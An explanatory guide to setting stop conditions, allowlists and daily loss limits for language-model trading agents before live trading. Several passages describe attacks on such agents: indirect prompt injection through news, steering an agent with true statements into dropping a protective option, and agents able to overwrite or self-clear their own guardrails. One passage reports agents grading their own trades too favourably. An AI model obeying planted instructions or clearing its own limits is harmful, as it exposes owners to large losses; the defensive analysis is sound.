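# Stop conditions for autonomous trading agents, set before live trading

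## How a trading agent's orders reach the market, and what a stop condition is

An autonomous trading agent is software that chooses trades and places orders without a person approving each one. Automated trading is decades old, but in many of the newer agents a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses the trades. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes the usual design as a loop. The agent takes in market information, draws on stored experience and reasons to a decision. An execution module then turns the decision into an order under risk constraints, and the outcome becomes input to the next round.

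Ordinary customers can now run such a loop on their own money. Robinhood, a US retail broker, opened a separate type of account to outside agents in May 2026. Coinbase, a crypto exchange that also offers US shares, followed in June. Robinhood began offering its own agents, built on OpenAI or Anthropic models, on 29 September, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026). *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a study of agents that trade options, cites a September count by the review site StockBrokers.com, which found that 7 of 14 brokers ran their own agent connection.

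An agent that places orders unattended needs a way to stop without human intervention. A stop condition is an observable event, written down in advance, that suspends the agent. A suspended agent cannot place new orders until an authorised person restarts it.

A hypothetical account holds $100,000 in large US shares. Its agent has so far done only paper trading (simulated orders, no real money), placing about 20 orders a day of about $2,000 each. Its turnover, the value of all purchases plus all sales in a period, is therefore about $40,000 a day, or two-fifths of the account. The standard deviation of its daily profit and loss is $800, so a typical day's gain or loss is under 1% of the account.

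### The path of one order

Suppose the agent decides to buy 10 shares of a large company at $200 each. At this stage the order is only text in the model's output. Software can record what the model read and wrote, but no one outside the model has received an order they could refuse. The record is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a model's written reasons may not match what it does. Xia and colleagues list this mismatch among the field's engineering problems and call for structured logs of decisions.

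A language model can't send an order by itself. It writes a tool call, a structured request that a surrounding program carries out. Many brokers accept these requests through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside services. In June 2026, Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* included separate tools for checking whether a symbol can trade, simulating an order and returning warnings, placing the order, and canceling it. The tool call is where the trade first has exact fields: symbol, side, quantity, order type and price. A program can log every field and compare it with a rule. Both the surrounding program and the service that receives the call can refuse it. Coinbase, for example, lets an agent use only the tools its owner approved when connecting it, and checks that approval on every call.

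The order then goes through the pre-trade check, a test outside the model that accepts or rejects each order before it is sent to the broker. The check can be very short because a separate program, the policy service, stores the agent's permissions and limits and determines whether an order is allowed. For the 10-share purchase, the policy service checks that the symbol is on the allowlist, which lists the only things the agent may trade, and compares $2,000 with the cap on a single order. It then checks running totals, including turnover and daily loss. Daily loss is the fall in account value since a fixed time of day, counting open positions but not deposits or withdrawals.

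The remaining total is exposure, the value of a position in one symbol plus the working orders that would enlarge it. A working order is one that the market has accepted but not yet filled or cancelled. It is easy to leave working orders out of the sum by mistake. Suppose the account holds $8,000 of the share and has two $2,000 purchases waiting in the market. A check that counts only the position measures exposure as $8,000 instead of $12,000 and allows a third $2,000 purchase. The account may then hold $14,000 by the close.

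Every response from the policy service is recorded with the order, the rule, the verdict and the time. A missing response can also be detected, and the check must be configured either to refuse the order in that case (fail closed) or to let it through (fail open).

An accepted order goes to the broker with a key that identifies the account. The broker can log the host it came from (a host is any machine or network address that the agent contacts, runs on or sends orders from). The broker can refuse the order for lack of funds or because the symbol can't trade, and US market-access rules require it to run risk checks. Those checks aren't designed around one customer's plans, so an order for $60,000 of one stock would probably pass if the account had the cash, even though it is thirty times the size of this agent's largest paper trade.

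The broker sends the order to an exchange or to another firm that executes it. The exchange can reject it, for instance during a trading halt. Otherwise it becomes a working order, which the account holder can try to cancel, though the cancellation may arrive after the fill. Once the order has filled, the only remedy is another trade in the opposite direction. Reports of acceptances, fills and cancellations go back to the broker and then to the policy service, which updates its totals. Until those reports arrive, the totals are slightly out of date, so an agent that sends several orders at once can get past a check that would have caught them if they had been sent one at a time.

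### What makes an event a stop condition

Three tests determine which of the many things that could worry an owner along this path can serve as stop conditions.

A program must be able to detect the event that triggers a stop condition. For example, it can check whether the agent sent an order for a symbol that is not on the allowlist, since both the order and the list are data. Before it can check whether the agent is trading recklessly, someone must define recklessness as a number that the program can compute.

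The event must also be detectable without interpreting the agent's intent. An order for a forbidden share might come from a mistyped ticker, a misread headline or a planted instruction in a web page, and the order looks the same in each case. The cause matters to the person who later decides on a restart, but the suspension does not depend on it. Wang and Saxena give another reason to check orders rather than motives or texts. An attacker can steer an agent with statements that are all true, which a content filter would not catch, but the order is a small formal object that a program can measure. They make the point about options, where the loss from a badly built order can be far larger, but a share order's symbol and size are just as easy to read.

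Finally, the consequence of meeting a stop condition must be fixed in advance. "If the account falls by a set amount, alert the owner, who will decide what to do" is an alarm, not a stop condition. It may be useful, but the agent keeps trading while the owner is asleep or deciding whether the loss is temporary.

Four kinds of event pass all three tests fairly easily: an order in a symbol the agent may not trade, a breached limit, contact with an unknown host, and the loss of the policy service.

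Stop conditions are crude. They will sometimes suspend an agent that has done nothing wrong, for example after a merger changes a company's ticker. They will also miss bad trading that stays within the limits, because twenty foolish $2,000 purchases of permitted shares trigger nothing until the losses add up. Their purpose is to limit the damage an agent can do, not to measure its skill. Whether the false stops are tolerable depends on the account. Here, a needless suspension means that roughly 20 orders a day go unplaced and someone has to spend time looking into it. It would do much more harm to an account that must keep adjusting a hedge, so the owner of that account would have to choose the conditions more carefully.

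### Rejecting, suspending and selling

The word "stop" is often used for several different actions, including rejecting an order and suspending the agent. Rejection affects only that order, so the agent can still send others. A model that has just had a $20,000 purchase rejected may well try ten purchases of $2,000, even without malicious intent, because splitting the order is a sensible response to an error message about size. Suspension prevents this by blocking every new order until a person steps in.

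Suspension alone leaves existing positions open, and working orders stay in the market unless a separate instruction cancels them. A kill switch blocks new orders and usually cancels working ones, for an agent, an account or a whole firm. A softer variant is reduce-only, in which the account accepts only orders that shrink an existing position.

Selling the positions means making trades that are large for the account, at whatever price the market offers just after something has gone wrong. A person can lift a suspension an hour later at little cost, but can't undo a sale of $100,000 in shares made at that hour's prices. A written stop condition therefore has to name which of these actions it triggers, because "stop the agent" doesn't specify any of them.

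A second distinction is between an attempt and a breach. An attempt is a forbidden order that the pre-trade check or a later check rejected, while a breach occurs when a limit is actually exceeded. If the cap on one order were $5,000 and the agent sent an order for $20,000, the order would be an attempt if a check rejected it, leaving the account unchanged, and a breach if it reached the market and filled.

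Either an attempt to exceed a limit or an actual breach can suspend the agent, but the likely causes differ. When the pre-trade check blocks an attempt, it has worked, and the likely fault is in the agent or in what it has been reading. A breach of the order-size cap suggests a fault in the check itself, which should have blocked the order. A breach of the daily-loss limit may involve no fault, because falling prices can carry the account past the limit without a new order. So a pre-trade check alone can't enforce a loss limit, and some program has to keep valuing the account between orders.

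### Why a rule in the prompt does not count

The easiest way to restrain an agent is to put rules in its prompt, the instructions the model receives. Examples are "never buy more than $5,000 of anything" and "stop for the day after losing $2,000." These rules help because a model that follows them most of the time will attempt fewer orders that break them. But they are not stop conditions, because only the model applies them. If it doesn't follow a rule, nothing outside the model detects the violation, and the order goes out.

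Stop conditions written in a prompt are weakest when someone is trying to manipulate the agent. An agent that reads news and social posts may read instructions that strangers have planted there, a technique known as indirect prompt injection. Those instructions then enter the same context as the owner's rule. Wang and Saxena therefore give only partial credit to any safeguard that depends on the model following an instruction. One of their cases is tasty-agent, an open-source project that requires order confirmation only in a prompt, while its order tool executes on a single call.

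Moving the rule into code helps only if the agent cannot change that code. OpenProphet, another project in the study, keeps every guardrail in one object that the agent can overwrite with a single call. In schwab-mcp, a human approves each order through the chat service Discord, unless the operator starts the program with a documented option that skips approval. Coinbase makes the same distinction in its documentation on agents' spending for paid research, where it says that telling an agent its budget does not create a limit that the company's servers enforce.

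### How common the checks are

Wang and Saxena, of Texas A&M University, provide the best count of such safeguards. Their count covers options agents, so it applies to a shares account only by analogy, though several of the systems also trade shares. They ran six searches on GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, and found 765 distinct projects. A keyword filter reduced these to 468, which they read against four criteria, keeping the 215 in which a language model plays a part in options decisions. They then added brokers' own agent interfaces and academic systems.

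They then scored 26 systems in depth. These included every system the search found in three groups: 8 broker interfaces, 2 academic systems, and 7 open-source projects with at least 20 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). The researchers chose the other 9, all less popular, because their designs differed in interesting ways. They marked each system on 18 safeguards. A safeguard earned full credit if the public material documents it and something outside the model enforces it. It earned partial credit if it relies on the model, is optional or off by default, or if the agent can clear it for itself.

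Of the 26 systems, 22 can place orders. Ten of the 22 enforce a pre-trade limit outside the model, and 5 have monitoring with a kill switch. Seventeen of the 26 can execute trades without a required human step.

The figure of 10 in 22 overstates the use of pre-trade limits. Six of the 10 systems belong to the hand-picked group, which, according to the study, can't support claims about how common anything is. Among the 15 order-placing systems in the complete counts, 4 have a pre-trade limit and 2 have a kill switch. The pre-trade limit category is also broader than its name suggests, because it includes mandatory human confirmation of every order. The interfaces of Interactive Brokers and TradeStation seem to qualify this way, but an agent that needs a person to confirm every order isn't autonomous in the sense used here.

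Based on the per-system evidence, only three systems have both safeguards: Agentic-Trader, alpaca-options-agent and Theta Desk. None has more than three stars, and alpaca-options-agent and Theta Desk do only paper trading. The study doesn't score automatic suspension separately. The closest criterion is enforced behaviour when prices jump, trading halts or data go stale, and none of the 26 systems gets full credit for it.

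These scores rate designs as described in public documents at one moment. A safeguard that a company runs but doesn't document counts as absent, and one that a user has switched off counts as present. The scores don't show whether a limit is $500 or $500,000, or how fast a kill switch works. Where code was public, reading it could reveal a gap. Webull's server, for example, contains controls on order value and quantity, but its checks on options orders never call them. Interactive Brokers and TradeStation don't publish code for their connectors, so outsiders can't check them for the same gap.

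The scores are also somewhat uncertain, because one person scored the first batch, language models helped with the rest, and no second coder checked for agreement. For example, the broker tastytrade's official server gets full credit for its pre-trade limit. The study reserves full credit for controls the agent can't clear, but the only built-in order gate in the evidence is a token that the agent both requests and redeems. The score may reflect another control. The general finding, that checks outside the model are patchy and rarer in widely used systems, doesn't depend on one such case. The study doesn't cover trading firms' private systems, which may be better or worse.

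### What customers can set today

Coinbase now offers its customers something close to a stop condition. When it launched Coinbase for Agents in June 2026, it promised to add limits on trade size and spending soon. They arrived on 11 November, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026). The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that the owner can set a maximum dollar size for each trade, a maximum volume over 24 hours, and an "auto-stop" at a chosen percentage loss on the portfolio. A fourth control, not yet available at the announcement, will let the owner choose which product categories the agent may trade, such as shares but not derivatives. The limits run on Coinbase's servers and the owner changes them from a logged-in account, so the agent can't alter them.

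Of the three limits, only auto-stop suspends trading. When the portfolio falls below the threshold, the agent stops placing trades until the owner turns trading back on, which meets all three tests. The other two limits reject individual orders and leave the agent running. The Paypers gives 5% as an example of an auto-stop threshold but does not specify the starting point for measuring the loss. A 5% loss since this morning is a very different trigger from a 5% loss since the owner funded the portfolio.

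Coinbase's own documentation, as it stood on 1 December 2026, covers the two spending limits in more detail and mentions neither auto-stop nor product permissions. A customer should therefore look for those two in the settings page and not take them for granted. The details it does give matter in practice:

- An owner who sets no limits gets no cap at all.
- The 24 hours are a rolling window, not a calendar day.
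- Coinbase values an order at submission and without fees, so a market order, which takes the best price available, can fill for more than the estimate that passed the check.
- If a limit applies and Coinbase can't value the order, it refuses the order.
- A spending limit never blocks a cancellation, and it does not apply to closing a position.

That last exemption makes the 24-hour figure narrower than turnover as defined above, since it seems to leave out sales that close a position. It is also hard to reconcile with the documentation's statement that a limit of 0 pauses all agent orders. If closing trades are exempt, an agent with a limit of 0 might still sell what it holds, and the setting would work as reduce-only. If they are not, the setting is closer to a full suspension. An owner can test this with one very small position.

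According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can place orders only in its own separate account, although it can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's accounts. If the agent only buys shares with cash, the customer can lose no more than the money put into that account. This protects the rest of the customer's savings, but if the customer moves the full $100,000 in the example into the account, all of it is at risk.

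In addition to the separate account, Robinhood asks the customer to approve each trade. In October 2026, *Put institutional power to work*, the product page for Robinhood's own agents, showed these approvals as on by default and listed agents that trade continuously or on a schedule as coming soon. A customer can also tell an agent to trade without asking, which removes this protection. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reports that customers get a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. At the May launch, Robinhood (2026) also advertised spending controls and the ability to disable agents instantly.

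The product page lists no loss threshold that would automatically suspend an agent. A person has to notice the problem and use the switch, and the page warns that AI-driven strategies may "be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". A customer who plans to rely on the switch should check beforehand whether it also cancels working orders.

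## Orders in symbols the agent may not trade

Suppose the allowlist for the $100,000 example account names 60 large US shares. The policy service refuses an order for anything else, including instruments that didn't exist when the owner wrote the list. A denylist names the forbidden instruments and lets the rest through. The New York Stock Exchange offers its member firms a denylist, limited to 200 symbols per firm identifier on its share markets (NYSE, 2025). Thousands of shares and funds trade in the US, so a denylist that short couldn't confine an agent to 60 of them.

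Accidental deletions also have opposite effects in the two lists. When a firm removes a symbol's entry at NYSE, the exchange switches off every control set for that symbol, so orders that should be blocked can go through. Deleting a symbol from an allowlist blocks orders the owner wanted, which does little harm and is easy to spot.

An instrument can also be on the list with no limits set for it. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (July 2024), a guide from the futures industry's trade body, advises blocking orders in any instrument that has no order size limit. The simplest way to do this is to store the limit in the same record as the permission, so that the agent cannot trade an instrument if its limit is missing. US and EU rules already require some professional firms to block orders in instruments they have no permission to trade, but a private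 owner has to set this up or find a broker that offers it. NinjaTrader's *Pre-Trade Risk* describes such a feature in a test version of an agent interface that trades only simulated money. The owner can list permitted products when connecting the agent, and the server checks each order against the list twice. The list is optional, and it restricts nothing if the owner leaves it empty.

### What an entry has to identify

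A ticker is a poor way to identify an instrument on the list because it can be reassigned to another instrument. META was the ticker of a metaverse-themed fund until 31 January 2022, according to Roundhill Investments' *METV Metaverse ETF*. On 9 June 2022, the company formerly called Facebook changed its ticker from FB to META, as Meta (2022) had announced. A list that identified an instrument only as "META" would have permitted trades in the fund in January and in the company's shares from 9 June.

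Each entry therefore needs an identifier that stays with the instrument. Meta's shares kept their CUSIP, the code that identifies US securities in settlement. Since October 2021, a CUSIP has stayed the same when a company changes its name, but S&P Global Market Intelligence's *CUSIP Permanence for Corporate and Mutual Fund Name Changes* notes that some earlier name changes required a new one. Other events can still change a CUSIP, and *Ticker Changes*, a help page from Dinari, which issues tokens backed by shares, warns that this can happen while the ticker looks identical. OpenFIGI, which promotes a rival code called the FIGI, says that a FIGI never changes and is never reused.

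The entry also needs a venue. A FIGI promoter quoted by A-Team Insight says that, unlike the FIGI, the ISIN, which is the usual international code, doesn't distinguish between exchanges. An entry with only an ISIN could let the agent trade the same share on a foreign exchange, in another currency and at hours when the owner's loss calculation isn't running.

The last two fields in the entry are side and order type. The example account may buy shares and sell what it holds, but it may not sell short, which means selling borrowed shares and hoping to buy them back for less. A short sale has no maximum loss because a share price has no ceiling. Permission to trade a symbol needn't cover every way of trading it. NYSE, for example, gives firms separate settings to reject short sales and market orders. The side check also has to count working orders, which are orders still waiting to fill. If the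 account holds 40 shares and has a working order to sell 40, a second order to sell 40 would leave it short once both fill.

The list will change over time, so the log of each verdict should include the version of the list that produced it. Otherwise, no one can tell a week later whether the agent tried a share that was never allowed or one that the owner had removed that morning. *AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes version rules that would suit an allowlist, although the system applies them to an agent's trading strategies. A proposed change takes effect only if the current file matches, byte for byte, the file the proposal started from, and only if the version number rises. A review before release had found that approving an old proposal could silently undo a tighter stop-loss set by a newer proposal. The same error in an allowlist would restore a symbol that the owner had removed.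 Zhang and Li let the agent revise its own trading rules but not its level of authority. An allowlist is part of that authority, so the agent should not be able to write to it.

### Why suspend an agent whose order the check rejected?

A rejected order leaves the account unchanged, and many trading systems take no further action. Cboe's *Risk Controls Summary* for its futures exchange says that a firm may keep submitting orders after one fails a pre-order limit. The exchange blocks new orders only after a completed trade has taken the firm past a limit. NinjaTrader gives the agent the reason for a refusal so that it can, for example, "pick another contract". *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a trading-agent benchmark that rejects and logs orders outside its permitted set of Chinese shares, then continues the run.

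Those choices make sense when a firm's own staff are watching, or when the money is simulated. When an agent is unattended, a rejected order is a sign that the orders the check accepts may also be wrong. If a planted instruction or a corrupted symbol table produced the forbidden order, it may also be affecting the agent's orders in permitted shares, which the check will not block.

The strength of this evidence depends on how often a healthy agent makes the same mistake. Suppose, purely for illustration, that on any given day there is a 1 in 500 chance that the agent has a fault. A healthy agent attempts a forbidden symbol on 1 day in 1,000, and a faulty one on 1 day in 2. Over 500,000 such days, the agent would be faulty on 1,000 and make an attempt on 500 of them. It would be healthy on the other 499,000 and make an attempt on 499 of them. An attempt therefore comes from a faulty agent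 in 500 cases out of 999, or about 50%. In the notation of Bayes' rule:

P(fault | attempt) = (0.002 × 0.5) / (0.002 × 0.5 + 0.998 × 0.001) ≈ 0.50

One rejected order raises the chance of a fault from 0.2% to about 50%. The increase is much smaller if healthy agents often mistype symbols. The table varies only this typo rate and assumes 252 trading days a year.

| Healthy agent makes an attempt on | Chance of a fault after an attempt on one day | Chance after attempts on two days | Needless suspensions if one attempt suspends |
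|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 1,000 | 50% | 99.8% | 1 in 4 years |
| 1 day in 100 | 9% | 83% | 2 or 3 a year |
| 1 day in 20 | 2% | 17% | 13 a year |
| 1 day in 5 | 0.5% | 1.2% | 50 a year |

How likely a fault must be to justify suspending the agent depends on the costs. If a needless suspension costs the owner $50 in time and unplaced orders, and a faulty agent left running loses $1,000 before another limit catches it, suspending is cheaper whenever the chance of a fault exceeds about 5% (50 divided by 1,050). At these costs, one attempt is enough to justify suspending an agent that errs on 1 day in 100 or less. For an agent that errs on 1 day in 20, the better rule is to reject the order, count it, and suspend on the second day with an attempt. At 1 day in 5, even two attempts are only weak evidence of a fault, and the owner should fix how the agent looks up symbols before relying on either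 rule.

The FIA guide advises disabling a strategy that has repeated the same execution a set number of times, until an authorised person re-enables it. Suspending an agent after a set number of rejected orders works the same way, except that the FIA rule counts filled orders. An ordinary program should keep the count, rather than a language model. *ReguSim* (2026), an evaluation of language models in financial compliance, found that models used as monitors paid too little attention to whether an order had been filled, cancelled, rejected or only placed, and a count of rejected orders depends on that distinction.

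The two-day column assumes that a healthy agent's mistakes on different days are unrelated, but often they are related, because an agent with one outdated ticker in its notes will repeat the error every day. A sensible counter therefore counts each forbidden instrument only once. The assumption about faulty agents can fail too. An attacker who knows the allowlist will steer the agent towards permitted shares, so the symbol rule, though good at catching crude faults, offers little protection against a careful attacker. If an agent steered this way strays outside the list on only 1 day in 50, the 50% in the first row falls to about 4%.

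It is hard to measure how often a healthy agent orders a wrong symbol. An agent that does so on 1 day in 20 has about a 5% chance of completing 60 days of paper trading without an error, so a clean record of that length can't establish a rate of 1 in 1,000. Published error counts don't provide the rate either. *StockBench* (2025), another trading benchmark, charts how often agents miscalculate share quantities or produce badly formatted orders, but neither error involves a wrong symbol.

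A better approach is to separate typing errors from orders for real but forbidden instruments. If a symbol matches no instrument, no trade could have happened, so rejecting and counting the order is enough. Tealstreet, a crypto trading terminal, refuses an unknown symbol instead of sending the order to the market the user has selected. An agent that is working properly can also check a symbol before ordering, and that check shouldn't count as an attempt. Once those cases are excluded, an order for a real instrument outside the list is rarer and is stronger evidence of a fault, so it should suspend the agent at once. This is a reasonable starting rule for the example account, and the owner can switch to counting if the first few suspensions turn out to have harmless causes.

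Some typing errors match a real instrument. *Generative AI on Wall Street* (2025) gives the example of a client who asks for APLE, a hotel property company, and an AI agent that buys AAPL, Apple. If the list of permitted symbols includes Apple but not the hotel company, it will block an order for APLE that was meant for AAPL, but not the mistaken order in the example.

### Ticker changes, unrequested shares and lookalikes

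It isn't always obvious whether the agent has tried to trade a forbidden symbol. An agent built on a model trained before June 2022 might well write FB when it means Meta. A list keyed to the CUSIP accepts META on the day of the ticker change, because the CUSIP stays the same. While FB matched nothing on the exchange, the policy service would reject and count an order for it without suspending the agent. Once an old ticker passes to another instrument, as META did, the same mistake produces an order for a real instrument outside the list, and the policy service suspends the agent. If the identifier changes, the policy service should refuse the instrument until a person confirms the new code. Dinari similarly disables an asset on its platform until its records point to the new identifier.

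A ticker change can also remove working orders. When Roundhill's fund gave up the META ticker, MIAX's *Trading Alert* (2022) told members of its options exchanges that MIAX would cancel all good-till-cancelled orders in the old symbol. The policy service should therefore fetch working orders again after a ticker change, or it may count cancelled orders towards exposure.

In a spin-off, a company gives its shareholders stock in a business it is separating from. The account then holds an instrument that isn't on the list, but this shouldn't suspend the agent, because it has sent no order. A problem arises when the agent tries to sell the shares. Zhang and Li never let a value cap block an order that closes an option position, because a check that prevents the owner from exiting a position is itself a hazard. The same reasoning supports a sell-only entry for the new shares, which lets the agent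 sell up to the number received and buy none. If the owner hasn't added the entry in time, the policy service should reject the sale and alert the owner. Suspension would be excessive, because selling shares the account already holds can't open a forbidden position.

An account can also receive shares through an option. A put gives its buyer the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price, called the strike. If the buyer exercises that right, whoever sold the put must buy the shares, which is called assignment. At a strike of $100, assignment would add $10,000 of stock to the example account, five times its usual order, without any order from the agent. The symbol rule again has no order to block, though the exposure limit may still apply. The owner can prepare by letting the agent sell puts only on shares it is also allowed to sell.

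Crypto tokens need a different identifier because anyone can create a token with the ticker of an established one. The entry has to name the blockchain and the address of the contract that issues the token. An order for a token with the same ticker but a different address is an order for a forbidden instrument and should suspend the agent. The agent may have made an innocent mistake, but the token could also be a fraudster's imitation.

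A fund that aims for twice the daily return of a permitted share has its own identifier, so an order for it fails the allowlist check and suspends the agent, however closely the fund follows the share. A denylist would miss any such fund launched after the owner last updated the list. An owner who wants to permit the fund should record the multiple in its allowlist entry, because $2,000 of the fund moves roughly as much in a day as $4,000 of the share.

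### When a permitted symbol hides a forbidden position

An options order can contain only symbols on the list and still create a position the owner would never have allowed. Wang and Saxena illustrate this with a bull put spread, a trade that makes money if a share stays above a certain price. The agent sells a put with a strike of $100 and buys another with a strike of $95, and the account keeps the difference between the two premiums, $1 a share. If the share price collapses, the account must buy at $100 but can sell at $95, losing $5 a share less the $1 it received. Each contract covers 100 shares, so the maximum loss is $400.

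Without the $95 put, the account is committed to buying shares at $100 even if they fall to zero. Wang and Saxena put the maximum loss at $9,900, which is about 25 times the maximum loss with the put and nearly a tenth of the example account. The exact figure would be slightly lower, because they keep the premium at $1 even though an agent that skips the put also saves its cost. The symbol check doesn't distinguish between the two trades because the underlying share is the same, and the agent's view of the market is the same too. An attacker could get the agent to drop the put by pointing out, truthfully, that such protection rarely pays out.

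The list therefore has to cover structures as well as symbols. If an account trades only shares, one line refusing all options is enough. An account that trades spreads needs a list of permitted combinations and a cap on each order's maximum loss, which the policy service computes. Wang and Saxena found that 4 of the 22 order-placing systems they scored compute a maximum loss and enforce it before entry. The calculation has to use the terms of the specific contract, because a corporate action can leave several series of options on one share. Cboe's *Risk Root (Symbol) Level* lists XYZ, XYZ1 and XYZ2 as an example, all with the underlying symbol XYZ. An adjusted series may no longer deliver 100 ordinary shares.

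Wang and Saxena recommend computing the maximum loss both for the whole order and for each leg alone, because a spread loses its protection if only the sold put fills or if the bought put is closed first. Taken literally, though, the per-leg test would reject nearly every spread, since the maximum loss on the sold put alone always exceeds a cap of a few hundred dollars. A workable rule is to apply the whole-order figure to a spread that the broker accepts as a single combined order, and the per-leg figure to legs sent separately. One of the scored systems, alpaca-options-agent, sends every spread as a single order for this reason.

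Closing orders need the same calculation. Zhang and Li exempt them, which is safe in AllPath because its agent can only buy options, so closing one always reduces risk. But in a bull put spread, selling the $95 put is also a closing order, and it raises the account's maximum loss from $400 to nearly $10,000. The policy service should compute the maximum loss of the position that would remain after a closing order, and reject the order if it raises that loss above the cap.

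## Limits on daily loss and turnover

An agent can pass every check on symbol and size and still lose money by repeatedly buying permitted shares at the wrong moment. A daily loss limit suspends the agent once its loss for the day reaches a set amount. The owner has to decide how to measure the loss before choosing the amount, because common methods can differ by thousands of dollars for the same account at the same moment.

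### What counts as the day's loss

The definition used here fits in one line:

daily loss = V₀ + F − V

V₀ is the account's value at a fixed reset time, F is deposits minus withdrawals since then, and V is the current value. If the example account starts at $100,000, then receives a $5,000 deposit and is now worth $103,100, the loss is $1,900. A program that ignored the deposit would show a gain of $3,100.

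Value means cash plus every open position at its current market price, minus commissions and fees. If the calculation left out open positions, a fall in a share's price would not count as a loss until the agent sold the share, and an agent that never sold would never reach the limit.

The daily loss and turnover figures should come from the broker's records, not from the agent's description of its own trading. Feng, Lau and colleagues (2026) show how much the two can differ in *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing*. Their system, Steward, used nine language-model agents to trade a $100,000 paper account from April to September 2026. One agent graded recent sales each evening and marked 134 of 163 as correct. Ordinary code then tracked prices after each sale. The positions sold on the agents' own decisions had made about $800 and would have gained another $19,900 if Steward had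 kept them.

V₀ and V also have to include the same things. FTMO, a firm that tests traders on simulated accounts, sets its daily limit from the midnight balance, which excludes open positions, but compares that limit with equity, which includes them. MQL5's *Your Daily Loss Guard Is Probably Watching the Wrong Number* explains that a position held past midnight carries its open loss into the new day. A trader with a $100,000 balance and an open loss of $2,500 starts the day with $97,500 in equity, $500 above a limit of $97,000, and can breach it without placing an order. *How is the daily drawdown calculated* describes another firm's rule, which counts open profit in the starting value, so a $50,000 account with $2,000 of open profit starts the day at $52,000. The formula values open positions in both V₀ and V, so every day starts at a loss of zero.

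For US shares, the 4 p.m. close in New York is a sensible reset time because any overnight fall then counts towards the next trading day. With a reset just after the morning open, the same fall would count towards the previous day and be cleared before the agent placed its first order. Markets that never close can use any fixed time, such as midnight UTC. The policy service should store the time zone with the reset time, because a rule tied to the computer's local clock can shift when the program moves to another server or the clocks change.

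After a loss triggers the daily limit, the agent must stay suspended even if prices recover. Otherwise it would switch on and off repeatedly while the loss moved around the limit. The next daily reset sets the loss back to zero but does not lift the suspension. If an authorised person restarts the agent on the same day, the restart must record a new starting value for measuring the loss, because the earlier loss may still be above the limit and would suspend the agent again at once.

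### How often a healthy agent reaches the limit

A daily loss limit will sometimes suspend a healthy agent that has a bad day. The rate of these false stops follows from a simple model in which profit and loss follows a random walk with no trend. If the daily result has standard deviation s and the limit is L, the chance that the account *closes* the day down by more than L is Φ(−L/s), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

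The account can also touch the limit and recover. From the moment it first touches −L, further gains and losses are equally likely, so half of those days close below the limit and half above it. Touching is therefore twice as likely as closing below:

P(loss reaches L during the day) = 2Φ(−L/s)

In the example account, s is $800, so a limit of $2,400 is three standard deviations. Φ(−3) is 0.00135, and doubling it gives a 0.0027 chance of a false stop each day, or about 0.7 false stops in a year of 252 trading days. A limit of $1,600 gives about 11 a year, and $3,200 gives one in about 60 years.

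The model ignores skill, but skill barely matters over a single day. *Stop-loss and Investment Returns* (Acar and Toffel, 2000) studies stops on a random walk with drift, which is an average tendency to gain or lose. If the example agent made $30 a day on average, it would hit the $2,400 limit about 0.6 times a year, compared with about 0.8 times if it lost $30 a day. The limit therefore barely distinguishes an agent that loses some $7,500 a year through poor judgement from one that earns the same amount.

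Some traders measure the loss from the account's highest value of the day rather than its starting value. CrossTrade's *Daily loss limits* recommends such a trailing limit to stop a trader from losing the whole morning's profit by the close. If the example account is up $1,500 at eleven and down $900 at three, it has lost $900 from the start of the day and $2,400 from its peak. A trailing limit also helps catch faults, because an agent that breaks down after a good morning can lose the morning's profit plus the $2,400 before a start-of-day limit trips.

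A trailing limit, measured from the day's peak, causes roughly twice as many false stops as a limit of the same dollar amount measured from the start of the day. In the random model, the gap between the account and its peak behaves like a random walk's distance from its starting point, which can reach L in either direction instead of only one. Raising the trailing limit to about $2,560 would bring the rate back to 0.7 false stops a year, making it a close alternative. Its remaining drawback is that one wrong price can create a false peak, and every later valuation that day then shows a loss that never happened. The example account uses the value at the start of the day, which is easier to check because the owner can compare it with the broker's statement.

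### Why the real rate is higher

Large losses are much more common in markets than the normal distribution implies. *When Do Stop-Loss Rules Stop Losses?* (Kaminski and Lo, 2014) tabulates daily returns on S&P 500 futures from 1993 to 2011. The worst was a fall of 9.88%, about eight times the daily standard deviation for the period, which should practically never happen under a normal distribution. In August 2007, a leveraged quantitative share strategy lost about 25% in three days. *WARNING* (2010), a paper on the limits of mathematical models in finance, puts the chance of such a loss under a normal distribution at about one in a trillion.

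The last column of the table replaces the normal distribution with a common fat-tailed one, Student's t with four degrees of freedom, scaled to the same $800. All the figures are illustrative.

| Limit | False stops, from the day's start | False stops, from the day's peak | From the day's start, with fat tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 53 a year | 106 a year | 38 a year |
| $1,600 | 11 a year | 23 a year | 12 a year |
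| $2,400 | 0.7 a year | 1.4 a year | 3 a year |
| $3,200 | 1 in about 60 years | 1 in about 30 years | 1 a year |

The simple formula, which ignores fat tails, becomes less reliable as the loss limit increases. Fat tails hardly change how often a $1,600 limit stops trading, but they make a $3,200 limit stop it once a year instead of once in 60 years.

Overnight price gaps can cause more false stops and push losses past the limit. If the paper record measured profit only during trading hours, the $800 standard deviation leaves out the overnight moves that the daily loss includes. Adding independent overnight moves with a standard deviation of $500 would raise the total to about $940 and the false stops at $2,400 to nearly 3 a year, even without fat tails. A fully invested account that opens 5% down has lost $5,000 before any program can react, so the account can lose more than the $2,400 at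 which the agent stops trading. This matters far more where a position has no maximum loss, and 13 of the 26 options systems scored by Wang and Saxena can reach such a position.

A short paper-trading record makes the estimate of volatility less certain. If the $800 daily standard deviation came from 60 days of trading, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $680 to $980, even with normally distributed results. Across that range, the number of false stops rises from one in ten years to three or four a year. The record may also come from a calm market. Kaminski and Lo fit a model that switches between a calm state and a turbulent one, with annual volatility of 10.3% and 33.0%. A fully invested $100,000 account would have a daily standard deviation of about $650 in the calm state and $2,090 in the turbulent one. In the turbulent state, it would be down $2,400 at some point on one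 day in four, even if the agent were working correctly.

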